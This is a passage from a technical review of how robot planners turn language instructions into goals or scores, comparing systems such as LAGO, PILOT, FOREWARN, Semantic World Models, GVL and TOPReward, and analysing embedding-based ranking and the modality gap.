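Since the first two models are the same size, the gain between them must come from the added clips. This supports the idea that the method's understanding of language can improve without new action data, which is one of its main attractions. But the test didn't involve moving a robot, and being closest to the right one of about nine states is much easier than being accurate enough to plan toward, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to planning.

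### A language-goal head for a frozen world model

LAGO trains the world model and the language mode together. Strohm and colleagues freeze the world model and add a language-goal head, a small network that turns the current latent state and a sentence into a target latent state. A laboratory could add such a head to a world model it already has.

They first needed scenes in which the words make a difference. PushT has a single block and a single goal region, so a sentence has nothing to choose between. They therefore built SLIM (small-object, language-instructed, multi-object pushing), a simulated flat arena with a disc-shaped pusher, up to three small objects and two coloured zones. Every scene comes with both a goal image and a sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone". There are four levels of difficulty:

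- On the easy level, the pusher only has to move to the named zone.
- On the medium level, the pusher, object and zone are in a straight line.
- On the hard level, they are slightly out of line, so the pusher has to steer the object.
- On the very hard level, all the distances are long.

Planning initially failed on SLIM even with goal images. The world model was LeWM, a small JEPA that learns its encoder from scratch together with its predictor. It solved 98% of PushT trials but only 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. A random action in SLIM changes very few pixels, since the pusher is small and seldom hits anything. The next latent state is therefore almost as easy to predict when the encoder ignores the pusher and the objects as when it tracks them. The trained encoder ignored them, and a probe network could not recover the pusher's position from the latent state any better than by always guessing the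 average position. All action sequences then had nearly the same cost, so the planner had no useful basis for choosing between them.

The researchers fixed this by training an extra network to infer the action from two successive latent states, which is possible only if the encoder keeps track of what the action moved. Success with goal images rose from 0.003 to 0.348, averaged over three training runs, and the extra network is not needed after training. Using a frozen DINOv2 encoder instead reached only 0.048 without the extra network and 0.163 with it. It is therefore worth checking that the latent space can support planning toward any target at all before evaluating a language target.

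The language-goal head has 1.1 million parameters. A frozen sentence encoder, MiniLM, embeds the instruction. The head uses attention to combine that embedding and the current latent state with the image's 256 patch tokens, so it can use the patches that show the red object or the green zone. Its output replaces the encoded goal image in the planning cost.

To train the head, the researchers generated 40,000 scenes in the simulator and rendered six frames of a push in each, with a sentence for the stage each frame showed. The head learned to predict the encoding of the next stage's frame from an earlier frame and the next stage's sentence.

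### What a single sentence achieves

In the main test, the head received one sentence describing the final state. It produced a target at the start of each 20-step episode and another halfway through. The table shows success rates with the best of the three repaired world models.

| Source of the target | Easy | Medium | Hard | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.368 |
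| Goal image, passed through a trained head | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.363 |
| Sentence, attention over patches | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.235 |
| Sentence, single latent vector only | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| Sentence with a colour not in the scene | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.025 |
| No planner, one fixed direction | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Every row shows a score of zero on the very hard level, where even a scripted controller given all the positions succeeded only 28% of the time within the step limit.

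The sentence worked nearly as well as the goal image for navigation, but it failed for pushing. On the medium level, the head did worse than a policy that ignores the goal and moves in one direction, although that policy had an advantage because the researchers chose its direction and duration after seeing the results. In the second row, a head trained on the same scenes but given a goal image as input matched the ordinary goal-image planner. The training scenes and the planner were therefore good enough, and the difficulty lay in turning a sentence into a target.

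Part of the problem may be how the researchers used the head. Its training data never paired a start frame with a final sentence, because each example covered only one stage. When the researchers gave it one sentence per stage, pushing performance rose to the level achieved with the goal image.

There is strong evidence that the colour word determines the target in the navigation task. To check whether the head had only learned where target zones usually lie relative to the pusher, the researchers swapped the two zones, so that a decoy of the wrong colour occupied the usual target position. In all 300 episodes, the pusher ended closer to the named zone than to the decoy. It succeeded in 252 of them, compared with 253 without the swap.

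The paraphrase tests are weaker evidence. One trained head kept 92% of its success on a pool of 107 sentence templates, but this is a mild test because the pool includes all 41 training templates. A better test used 31 templates with object and zone nouns that were absent from training. The head kept 84% of its success on these, and its navigation success fell only from 0.88 to 0.78. But it had so little success at pushing that these tests couldn't show whether paraphrases affect pushing.

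### Generated pictures as targets on a real robot

A pretrained video model can also turn an instruction into targets. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) gives the current camera image and the instruction to the video model Wan, which generates a short video of the task. *PILOT* then encodes six evenly spaced frames with the world model's own encoder and uses them as subgoals. Generating video is slow, but the system does it once per episode rather than once per candidate. A person can also look at the frames before the robot moves.

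PILOT also gives the instruction to a fine-tuned VLA, π₀, which proposes actions. The CEM search starts from this proposal instead of random motions, and can move away from it if the world model predicts that other actions will get closer to the subgoal.

The researchers tested four pick-and-place tasks on a UR5e arm, with 20 trials each. The table shows the average success rates.

| System | Success |
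|---|---|
| Planning toward a real photograph of the finished task | 0% |
| π₀ alone | 13.8% |
| Generated subgoals | 55.0% |
| Generated subgoals and π₀'s proposals | 68.8% |

A sentence did better than a real photograph here, for much the same reason as in Kingdom. The planner looked only two steps ahead, too few for a photograph of a distant goal to guide it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about photographs in general, since a person could also have supplied photographs of the intermediate stages. It does show that a language-to-target system can work on real hardware without anyone photographing a goal. The four test tasks were the ones in the training demonstrations, so it is unknown how the system would handle unfamiliar instructions.

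### PiJEPA: language in the proposals but not in the cost

Language can also guide a planner without specifying its goal. In *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation*, Chahe and Zhou (2026) describe PiJEPA, a system for mobile robots. The robot policy Octo takes an instruction such as "move towards the stairs" and proposes four action sequences. Their mean and spread initialize a sampling search similar to CEM. The search then minimizes the latent distance to an encoded goal image, without using the instruction.

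Chahe and Zhou compared the planned routes with recorded ones. The table shows the average error in final position for two encoders.

| Method | DINOv2 | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Octo alone | 3.19 m | 3.02 m |
| Search without Octo | 3.23 m | 3.29 m |
| Best of Octo's four proposals | 3.15 m | 2.87 m |
| PiJEPA | 3.12 m | 2.88 m |

The improvements are small, and with V-JEPA 2 the search led to a final position no better than picking the best of Octo's proposals did. Language also caused one of the failures. Octo was told to "follow the building" in a scene with several buildings, and it headed for the wrong one.

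This arrangement helps the search, but someone still has to specify the goal by supplying an image of it. If the image and the instruction disagree, plans that match the image have lower cost, and the instruction affects the result only to the extent that the search stays near its starting point.

### The data each environment needs

A goal-image planner needs no captions. LAGO was trained on 10,000 expert demonstrations with instructions, in addition to 50,000 recorded transitions with actions. Strohm and colleagues' head needed 40,000 scenes in which a simulator could place every object and render the result, which is rarely possible for a real kitchen. PILOT needed only 10 demonstrations per task and about five hours of unstructured robot play, because both Wan and π₀ had already been trained on very large datasets.

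LAGO might work with fewer demonstrations. In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) trained a similar subgoal predictor for a single PushT task, without language. It succeeded in 82% of trials when trained on 8,318 demonstrations and in 76% when trained on 200 carefully selected ones. A predictor that must also learn what many different instructions mean would presumably need more.

The data also limit which words a system can use. EmbeddingGemma and MiniLM learned from text alone, so they can place "cooktop" near "stove" but have no information about what a stove looks like. LAGO and the language-goal head have to learn that from their own captioned scenes, while GWM gets it from its embedding model. PILOT's video model may also provide some of this knowledge, but the experiments did not test this.

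### One target for many acceptable states

A more basic difficulty is that a sentence usually describes many states, while these systems plan toward one target at a time. Strohm and colleagues point out that their head has to map a set of goal states to a single latent vector.

Suppose the instruction is "put the cup next to the plate". The plate is at position 0, and the cup ends up on the left, at −1, in half of the demonstrations and on the right, at +1, in the other half. A network trained with squared error does best by predicting the average, 0. That prediction has an error of 1 every time, while predicting +1 would give an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. With 0 as its target, the planner tries to put the cup on the plate, because a cup there has an error of 0 and a cup placed correctly on the right has an error of 1. In a real latent space, the average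 of two encodings may not correspond to any possible scene.

If all the demonstrations put the cup on the right, the target will at least be a valid state, but the planner will aim for the right even when a jug is there and the left is free.

The experiments so far mostly avoid this problem because coordinates specify one place and "below the princess" in Kingdom means one tile. But routes are more ambiguous than destinations. If some demonstrations pass a pond on the left and others on the right, an averaged subgoal could lie in the pond. This may be one reason LAGO's subgoals become less reliable on long routes, but the researchers did not test it.

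Sampling one possible target instead of averaging them would avoid the invalid ones. In short PushT trials, Masip and colleagues' subgoal predictor succeeded 96% of the time when it sampled with a diffusion model and 77% when it was trained with squared error. The figures were 92% and 89% in longer trials, and 82% and 81% from random starting positions. This is only weak support for sampling, because the squared-error version also relied on a history of past states that short trials don't provide, and Masip and colleagues attribute its lower score to that. PILOT's video model also generates one particular future. But sampling still commits the planner to one of the acceptable states, which may be the one that the jug is blocking.

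A planner could sample several possible end states and use the distance to the nearest one. Or it could go back to judging each predicted future against the instruction itself, so that a cup on either side of the plate counts as a success. Embedding similarity can do this in principle, as can a generative VLM asked whether the cup is next to the plate.

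## Asking a generative vision-language model to judge predicted futures

A planner can also give each predicted future to a generative vision-language model (VLM) and ask whether that future fulfils the instruction. The main argument for this approach is that a generative VLM processes the instruction and the image features in the same network, so the words can influence which features matter. A CLIP-style image encoder compresses a future into one vector without using the instruction, and GWM's readout does the same with its predicted tokens. If the vector leaves out a detail, comparing it with the text cannot recover that detail. A generative VLM can also use knowledge that the instruction leaves unstated. For example, if a cup has oil on its handle, a model that connects oil with slipping should rate a future higher if the robot holds the cup by the rim.

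### VLMPC: locating the goal and tracking it through predicted video

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMPC*, used VLMs together with a model that predicts video frames. Suppose the robot must put a bottle in a bowl without hitting a cup. GPT-4V picks out the next object to approach, which is first the bottle and later the bowl, and any obstacles, such as the cup. A second VLM, Qwen-VL, draws boxes around them in the current camera image. A small tracking network then follows the boxes through every predicted video. For each predicted frame, the cost adds

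(distance from gripper to sub-goal) − (distance from gripper to obstacle)

The VLMs never receive the predicted videos, so the number of queries does not grow with the number of candidates. The modular planner that Li and colleagues compared with GWM similarly uses a VLM to interpret the sentence, and uses geometry for the rest.

But this cost can express only nearness and avoidance, and it expresses even those imperfectly. If the bottle is at position 0 on a line and the cup is at −10, a gripper at the bottle has a cost of 0 − 10 = −10. A gripper that overshoots to +5 has the same cost, 5 − 15 = −10, so the cost does not favor stopping at the bottle.

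Zhao and colleagues tested the system on a UR5 arm, with 30 trials per task. When given a goal image, the planner could also use the pixel distance to that image.

| Task | Success, goal image | Success, instruction | Time, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a towel | 77% | 73% | 185 s |
| Put a banana in a bowl | 60% | 47% | 231 s |
| Turn on a lamp | 83% | 87% | 143 s |
| Wipe up water | 37% | 23% | 332 s |

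Overall, the robot succeeded in 77 of 120 trials with goal images and 69 of 120 with instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. The difficulty of the task affected success more than the kind of goal did. Wiping up water involves two sub-goals and an obstacle, and the VLMs sometimes located the wrong sub-goal.

### FOREWARN: describing latent rollouts in words

FOREWARN, the system in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), chooses a plan using a VLM connected to a latent world model, without decoding any images.

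1. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations of the task proposes 100 plans, and a filter merges similar ones until six remain.
2. A DreamerV3 world model predicts 64 latent states for each plan.
3. A linear layer turns every fourth latent state into an input token for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing the model's usual image tokens.
4. The Llama model describes each rollout, for example as the robot grasping the cup by the handle.
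5. The same model reads the six descriptions and the instruction, and picks a plan.

An ordinary VLM cannot interpret another network's latent states, so the researchers fine-tuned the model used in step 4 on recorded attempts they described by hand. They then checked how often its descriptions were correct for two tasks, grasping a cup and picking up a bag of chips.

| Model and input | Correct descriptions |
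|---|---|
| FOREWARN, predicted latent states | 82% |
| FOREWARN, latent states of the real future | 85% |
| GPT-4o, images of the real future | 52% |
| GPT-4o, images decoded from the prediction | 35% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, current image and planned actions | 37% |

The second row, a true-future test, shows that perfect prediction would have added only about 3 points. GPT-4o was wrong about half the time even with real images, often about where the gripper touched the object. It had no fine-tuning on these tasks and dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better. In the last row, a VLM with the same fine-tuning data could not work out the outcome from the actions alone, which shows the value of the world model.

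The most informative experiment changed the instructions but kept the robot's abilities the same. The cup task was originally to serve water to a guest, which favours holding the cup by the handle. In the new instruction, the handle had oil on it, which favours the rim. For the chips, the aim changed from not crushing them to not dropping the bag. The instruction for a third task, moving a fork to a bowl, changed in a similar way. The table averages the three tasks, with 20 trials for each.

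| Method | Original instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20% | 40% |
| FOREWARN | 73% | 70% |
| Success classifier on latent states | 73% | 10% |
| VLM fine-tuned to pick plans directly | 57% | 33% |

The classifier did as well as FOREWARN on the original instructions. On the new ones it did worse than the policy alone, because it still favoured the outcomes that were right under the original instructions. The VLM that picked plans without describing them also lost its advantage. Fine-tuning FOREWARN on descriptions seems to have left it able to use its general knowledge when making the final choice. This fits the WISER results, where robots fine-tuned to map instructions directly to actions often failed on new pictures and wording.

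*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025), from Meta, describes a related system that predicts future states directly as text. A separately trained critic measures how far the described states are from the goal. The system's main test is planning the steps of everyday activities, which are easier to put into words than the exact path of a gripper.

### Semantic World Models: predicting the answer instead of the future

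Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, removed the predicted state. They fine-tuned PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about the situation after a sequence of actions, given the current image and those actions. For training, a program looked up the objects' positions in simulated recordings up to 20 steps after each starting image and generated questions with known answers, such as whether the red star was touching the blue cube.

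A task becomes a list of questions Qᵢ, each with a desired answer Aᵢ and a weight Wᵢ. The cost of an action sequence a from the current image o is

C(a) = −Σᵢ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ | o, a, Qᵢ)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer. For pushing one block to another, the researchers asked whether the blocks were touching (weight 0.8) and whether they were closer together (weight 0.2). Here is the cost of three plans, with invented probabilities of "yes".

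| Plan | Touching | Closer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the star into the cube | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| Pushes the star part of the way | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.26 |
| Misses the star | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.06 |

If the model only wrote "yes" or "no", the last two plans would get the same answer to the first question. The probabilities and the second question help the search make progress before any plan achieves contact. The desired answer can also be "no", as it was when Berg and colleagues had the robot separate two blocks.

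With a sampling search similar to CEM, the robot reached a block and separated blocks in every trial, and reached a cube in 97% of trials. Sampling was too slow for harder tasks, so the researchers started from a policy's proposed actions and improved them by following the gradient of the score through the VLM. This raised average success from 14% to 82% on five pushing tasks and from 45% to 76% on three stacking tasks.

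A comparison system generated the future image with a video model, evaluated it with the same kind of questions, and reached 45% and 47%. It searched by sampling a few candidates instead of using gradients, so predicting images rather than answers does not explain the whole gap.

A person or a model still has to turn the instruction into questions. When GPT-5.1 did this for tasks with two successive pushes, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with 56% when the researchers wrote the questions. Getting the training answers is a bigger obstacle outside a simulator, where no program has access to the objects' true positions. Berg and colleagues suggest that another VLM could supply them. In a small test on real robot images, Google's Gemini Embodied Reasoning model answered 87% of such questions correctly.

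### GVL: estimating progress from shuffled frames

A planner could measure progress through an unfinished task by asking a VLM what percentage of the task is complete. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that this works badly if the model receives a video in its normal order, because it tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the video shows.

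Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames so that the model can't use a frame's position in the prompt as a clue. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments, receives the first frame as a reference, followed by 30 frames in random order, and estimates the percentage of the task completed in each. It produces all the values in one response, so each can depend on the earlier ones. When the researchers asked about one frame at a time, the values were useless.

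They measured this with value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the frames' true order. A VOC of 1 means that the values rise throughout the video, and −1 means that they fall throughout. For n frames with no tied values,

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by value. Suppose two models score five frames of a robot successfully putting a cup on a plate.

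| Model | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0.9 |
| B | 10% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 1.0 |

Model A has frames 3 and 4 in the wrong order, so two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0. Its VOC is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Model B has a perfect VOC, although its completion estimate for the finished task is only 14%. A model that only counted frames would also score 1.0, whatever the instruction.

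GVL's average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1, a large collection of robot demonstrations, while asking about single frames gave −0.08 on part of the same collection. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, the median was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example of the same task with the correct percentages. Problems with the recordings can also lower VOC. The average on DROID was −0.01, and Ma and colleagues found that the arm or the objects were hidden from the camera in many of its low-scoring videos.

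A planner could shuffle the endings of its candidate plans and put them in one GVL prompt. But VOC, like Robometer's correlation with time, measures only how well scores follow the order of frames within one recording, so a high VOC doesn't show that GVL would rank the endings of different plans correctly.

### TOPReward: reading the probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that many VLMs understand the video but are poor at expressing progress as a number. Their prompt contains the video so far, in its normal order, and a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction. The model is asked whether this is true, but it doesn't have to write anything. The score is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word:

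r = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

If this probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and then 0.50 as the video continues, the score rises from −3.9 to −2.3 and then −0.7. No training is necessary, but the user needs access to the model's probabilities.

The researchers compared TOPReward with GVL on 33 public robot datasets and on 497 successful recordings from ManiRewardBench, their own collection. They also included Robometer, the reward model trained on a million recordings. The table gives the average VOC.

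| Method and model | Public datasets | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| GVL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | – |
| TOPReward, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | – |
| Robometer | 0.84 | 0.86 |

TOPReward, which reads the probability, worked far better on both open models than GVL, which asks for percentages, but GVL did better on Gemini. Gemini's interface puts every prompt into a chat format, and Chen and colleagues found that this formatting can greatly weaken TOPReward on open models.

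TOPReward uses frames in their normal order, so it might mainly reward longer videos. Chen and colleagues warn that a score could get a high VOC while ignoring the instruction, so they also scored finished videos against the instructions for other tasks. They report that the score is sensitive to the instruction and not explained by time alone. A preference for longer videos would matter less to a planner, since its candidates usually have the same length. The planner would need raw scores that are comparable between candidates, which VOC does not measure.

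### How accurate are current VLMs as judges?

The broadest comparison is *RoboReward* (2026), which tested 22 VLMs, including leading commercial models and open ones, on recordings of real robots with labels checked by people. RoboReward 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned to assign rewards, was the most accurate overall, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. The accuracy of the leading general-purpose models varied widely between robots and scenes, so a VLM that judges one robot well may not judge another well.

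In RoboReward's experiments, more accurate rewards also led to better reinforcement learning, and even small errors could noticeably affect how much a policy improved. The 22-model comparison dates from January 2026, so it does not cover newer models. One of these, Robometer, has since ranked robot attempts more accurately than RoboReward.

### The cost of a slow judge

Speed is the main obstacle to using a generative VLM as a judge. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* includes a timing test of the reward model from *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This model is a generative VLM trained to estimate progress, using 35 million samples from robots, simulators and videos of people. It took 451 milliseconds to score one observation, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for a fine-tuned LIV model.

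The table applies these speeds to a CEM search with 150 candidates per round, assuming the planner scores one observation per candidate, one at a time. It excludes the time needed to predict the futures.

| Scorer | One candidate | One round of 150 | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 451 ms | 68 s | 11 min |
| Fine-tuned LIV | 3.7 ms | 0.6 s | 6 s |

LAGO took 11 milliseconds to predict all its subgoals for a planning step. The LAGO paper excluded Robo-Dopamine from its planning experiments as too slow, so it did not test whether Robo-Dopamine's judgements would have led to better plans.

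Planning with Semantic World Models is also slow, even though they generate no images. A search with 128 samples took 4.5 seconds. The search that produced the near-perfect reaching results used 5,760 samples, which at the same rate would take over three minutes for each short sequence of actions.

### Using the VLM less often

Batching is the simplest way to speed up scoring. The timing test processed one observation at a time, but a graphics card can usually process several together more efficiently. If a batch of 16 took no longer than a single observation, Robo-Dopamine could score 150 candidates in about 4.5 seconds. That is a best case, because large models often use much of the card's capacity on a single input.

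A planner can also consider fewer candidates. FOREWARN's world model and VLM take 3.7 seconds to predict and judge six plans, and the VLM accounts for nearly all of that time. This approach works only if the policy proposes at least one good plan. Berg and colleagues instead used gradients to improve a single plan, which took 1.6 seconds. On three pushing tasks, their method succeeded in 80% to 86% of trials when it started from the policy's proposals and 46% to 58% when it started from random actions.

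*Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025), a follow-up to VLMPC, uses fewer queries by judging whole trajectories. It also drops video prediction to save time, though the researchers say this may make the robot worse at handling unexpected events.

A third option is to search with a fast score and use the VLM only to check a shortlist. Scoring 150 candidates with LIV and the best five with Robo-Dopamine would take about 2.8 seconds at the measured speeds. The VLM could then reject a future that only superficially matches the instruction, but it could not recover a good future that the fast score had already discarded. The shortlist should also contain plans that differ from each other. By the last round of a CEM search, most candidates are small variations on one plan, so if that plan puts the cup on the wrong plate, the VLM may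 have no correct alternative. Grouping similar plans before choosing the shortlist, as FOREWARN does, would help keep such alternatives.

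## Do embedding scores rank predicted futures correctly?

The approaches differ most directly on whether text-video similarity is accurate enough to plan with. Li and colleagues use it to choose between candidate motions. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* calls such scores noisy, and LAGO uses language only to set a target. Each position is supported by an experiment.

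A planner only needs the scores to be in the right order. If one of twelve candidate motions puts the cup on the plate, that motion must score highest, whether its score is 0.9 or 0.2.

The wrong motion can rank first because of an error in the score or in the world model's prediction. The gripper can also hide the cup from the camera, so even a perfect prediction of the image would not show where the cup is.

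A true-future test scores recordings of each candidate's real outcome, which rules out prediction errors. Any remaining errors come from the score or the camera view, and a second camera helps separate the two.

### Four embedding models on WISER

Li and colleagues ran this test on WISER's 288 test tasks, in which a robot must put a particular cube on a particular picture. They kept the planner and its twelve candidates the same and changed only the embedding model. WeMM-Embedding is a video-language embedding model from WeChat, and Perception Encoder is a CLIP-style model from Meta.

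| Embedding model | Right cube | Right picture | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| WeMM-Embedding, 9 billion | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion | 67% | 40% | 33% |
| Perception Encoder | – | – | 0% |

The two large models rank the futures well, and since they come from different developers, the result isn't specific to Qwen. The small Qwen model found the right cube far more often than the 25% expected by chance, but its 40% on pictures is slightly below the 44% that GWM reached with no prediction, when it was choosing almost at random. The small model seems to handle the colour words and positions needed to find the cube, but to lack the general knowledge needed to find the picture, such as which restaurant chain has golden arches.

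The zero for Perception Encoder is strange, because a planner whose score ignored the instruction and always ranked the same motion first would still complete one task in twelve. Each scene has one task for every motion. Li and colleagues give no reason for the result. The planner chooses again every second, so if the top-ranked motion kept changing, it might have abandoned each motion before finishing it. The goal vector may also have been less useful because a CLIP-style text encoder cannot take in the current image along with the instruction. The zero shows that this combination of model and planner failed, but it is weak evidence about how much the model understands.

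The researchers also used true futures to choose the planner's settings. Six frames over three seconds worked best, and success fell when the clips covered too short a time or contained only two to four frames. The first half-second of a reach looks much the same whichever cube the arm is heading for, so a planner that looks only one or two short steps ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, would give an embedding model little to rank.

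### How much the prediction adds to the error

Replacing true futures with predicted ones lowered success by 6 percentage points with Qwen3-VL-Embedding and by 12 with WeMM-Embedding, from 88% to 76%. Most of the additional errors with WeMM-Embedding were wrong pictures. WeMM-Embedding represents a clip with 336 tokens and Qwen3-VL-Embedding with 1,620, so WeMM-Embedding's predictor may have less spatial detail, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. An embedding space that is good for ranking real clips can evidently be less good for prediction, so a developer choosing an embedding model should measure both.

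The ranking can be correct even if the predictions are not very accurate. The version of GWM trained on real robot data predicted features for new clips that had an average cosine similarity of 0.846 with the true features. The same model chose the right object for all 14 instructions in the simulated tabletop test. Predictions for different motions in one scene probably share much of their error, such as a slightly wrong background, and an error that shifts all the scores equally does not change their order.

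### The same test with a search

LAGO tested language scores under harder conditions. It gave the planner the true dynamics, so every candidate future was a real rendered outcome, but it had CEM search for a plan instead of supplying a short list of finished motions. In each of 10 rounds, CEM sampled 300 sequences of 10 actions and kept the best 30.

The two environments were Kingdom, with routes of 6 steps, and OGBench Scene, where a simulated arm operates a drawer and a window and moves a cube. The table gives success rates. LAGO planned with its own predictions, while the three other scores were given perfect ones.

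| Score | Kingdom | OGBench Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| LIV | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| LIV, fine-tuned on each environment | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| LAGO | 97.0% | 55.3% |

The first two scores were nearly useless, and the world model cannot be the cause. A short horizon cannot explain the failures in Kingdom either, because the goal was 6 steps away and the planner looked 10 steps ahead.

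Fine-tuning helped LIV a lot, so the original problem was probably due in large part to unfamiliar images. A cartoon knight on a grid looks nothing like the kitchen videos in LIV's training data. Fine-tuned LIV still trails LAGO by 44.4 points in Kingdom. In OGBench Scene the difference is only 6.6 points, which could be due to chance, since the margins of error are 5.6 points for LIV and 2.4 for LAGO.

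Even the large difference in Kingdom may not come entirely from the kind of score. LAGO plans toward intermediate targets, which the other planners lacked, and without them it failed completely on longer Kingdom routes. Fine-tuned LIV and LAGO therefore differ in both their scoring space and their use of subgoals. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* presents the result as evidence for grounding language in the world model's own space, but the result is good evidence for LAGO as a whole and weaker evidence for the grounding specifically.

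### Why the two tests do not settle the dispute

In both tests, Perception Encoder without adaptation could not guide a planner even when every future it scored was real, so a better world model would not have helped. The choice of scoring model also mattered a great deal in both tests. On WISER, success with the same planner ranged from 0% to 93%.

LAGO and WISER disagree about whether any embedding score is good enough, but their tests don't overlap. LAGO's embedding baselines were a general-purpose CLIP-style model and LIV, which builds on CLIP. It did not test a large video-language embedding model such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. WISER did test large models, but only on choosing among twelve motions, each of which puts a specific cube on a specific picture.

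Picking from 12 candidates is much easier than ranking the 3,000 sequences that LAGO's planner samples for one decision. Suppose exactly one candidate succeeds, and its score before random error is higher than the others' by three standard deviations of that error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the successful candidate comes first about 89% of the time among 12 candidates but only about 30% of the time among 3,000, because one of the many failures often gets a large enough error to come first. The example exaggerates the problem for a real search, since similar futures have similar errors and CEM only needs to keep some good candidates in each round. But it shows why 93% on WISER does not predict how well the same score would work in Kingdom.

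WISER's candidates also differ in ways that words describe well, whereas most sampled futures in a search differ by only a few centimetres of gripper movement. Some evidence on how well the score ranks such similar futures comes from Li and colleagues, who had the robot push a named cube using a small CEM search, with 30 samples refined over five rounds. The robot succeeded in only about half of the 300 trials, but it never moved a cube of the wrong colour. The score was thus reliable for identifying the object, but not for choosing the motion that would push it. The researchers didn't repeat the test with true futures, so some of the failures may come from the prediction or the search rather than the score.

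### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

A common suspicion about embedding scores is that images and sentences do not really share a space. The usual evidence is the modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors that GenRL's aligner had to bridge. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) measures the gap as the squared distance between the average image and text vectors.

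For ranking, most of this gap does not matter. Write the vector of a future as s = μ + r, where μ is the average image vector and r is what distinguishes this future from the average. Its score for an instruction with vector g is

s · g = μ · g + r · g

The first term is the same for every future, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But it varies between instructions, which makes a fixed success threshold unreliable. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, this term is the offset μ · g.

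| Instruction | Offset | Score of a success | Score of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the plate | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Close the drawer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The successful future ranks first under both instructions. But a threshold of 0.24, which works for the cup, would accept a drawer that is still slightly open.

GenRL needed its aligner to correct the text vector's location, because its connector takes that vector as input. A planner that only ranks futures may not need this correction.

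An offset is harmless only if it is the same for every candidate. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between the two averages accounts for most of the gap but not all of it. The rest is information that only one kind of input has, such as cropping artefacts in a picture. This information varies from picture to picture and stays in r. If the arm casts a shadow in one future but not in another, the shadow can change how the two are ranked, even though the instruction does not mention it.

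Some images, which search engineers call hubs, score well for almost any text. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) examined one CLIP model's errors when searching for photographs by caption, which is the same operation as ranking futures by instruction. In 41% of the errors, the top-ranked photograph was a hub. A planner would have a similar problem if one candidate future scored well whatever the instruction.

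### Why closing the gap can make the ranking worse

Subtracting the average from each kind of vector brings the two clusters together, but it can change the order of the scores. If a planner subtracts μ from every image vector and scores each image by its inner product with g, the order stays the same. With cosine similarity, the order can change, because each resulting vector is also rescaled to length one and the scaling factor differs from image to image. Subtracting the average text vector from g can also change the order, because the amount this takes off each score depends on the image.

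The experiments suggest such changes often hurt. Alomari and colleagues found that removing the gap made retrieval worse on every CLIP model they tested. They improved retrieval on all 21 models in their main test by finding directions in the space where wrong pairs agree more than right ones, and shrinking those directions by about 10%. This left most of the gap in place and reduced the typical share of errors that landed on hubs from 28% to 19%. The correction takes seconds to compute from 25,000 captioned pairs. It would be easy to try in a planner, though everyday photographs differ from each other far more than a planner's candidate futures do.

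Dhimoïla and colleagues closed the gap without loss by removing only features that respond to one kind of input. This is compatible with Alomari and colleagues' result, because the directions they removed also carried useful content. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to quality. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but image classification accuracy did not follow the same pattern.

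These measurements concern models with separate image and text encoders, so they may not apply to Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which processes images and text with one transformer.

### Ranking cannot tell the robot when to stop

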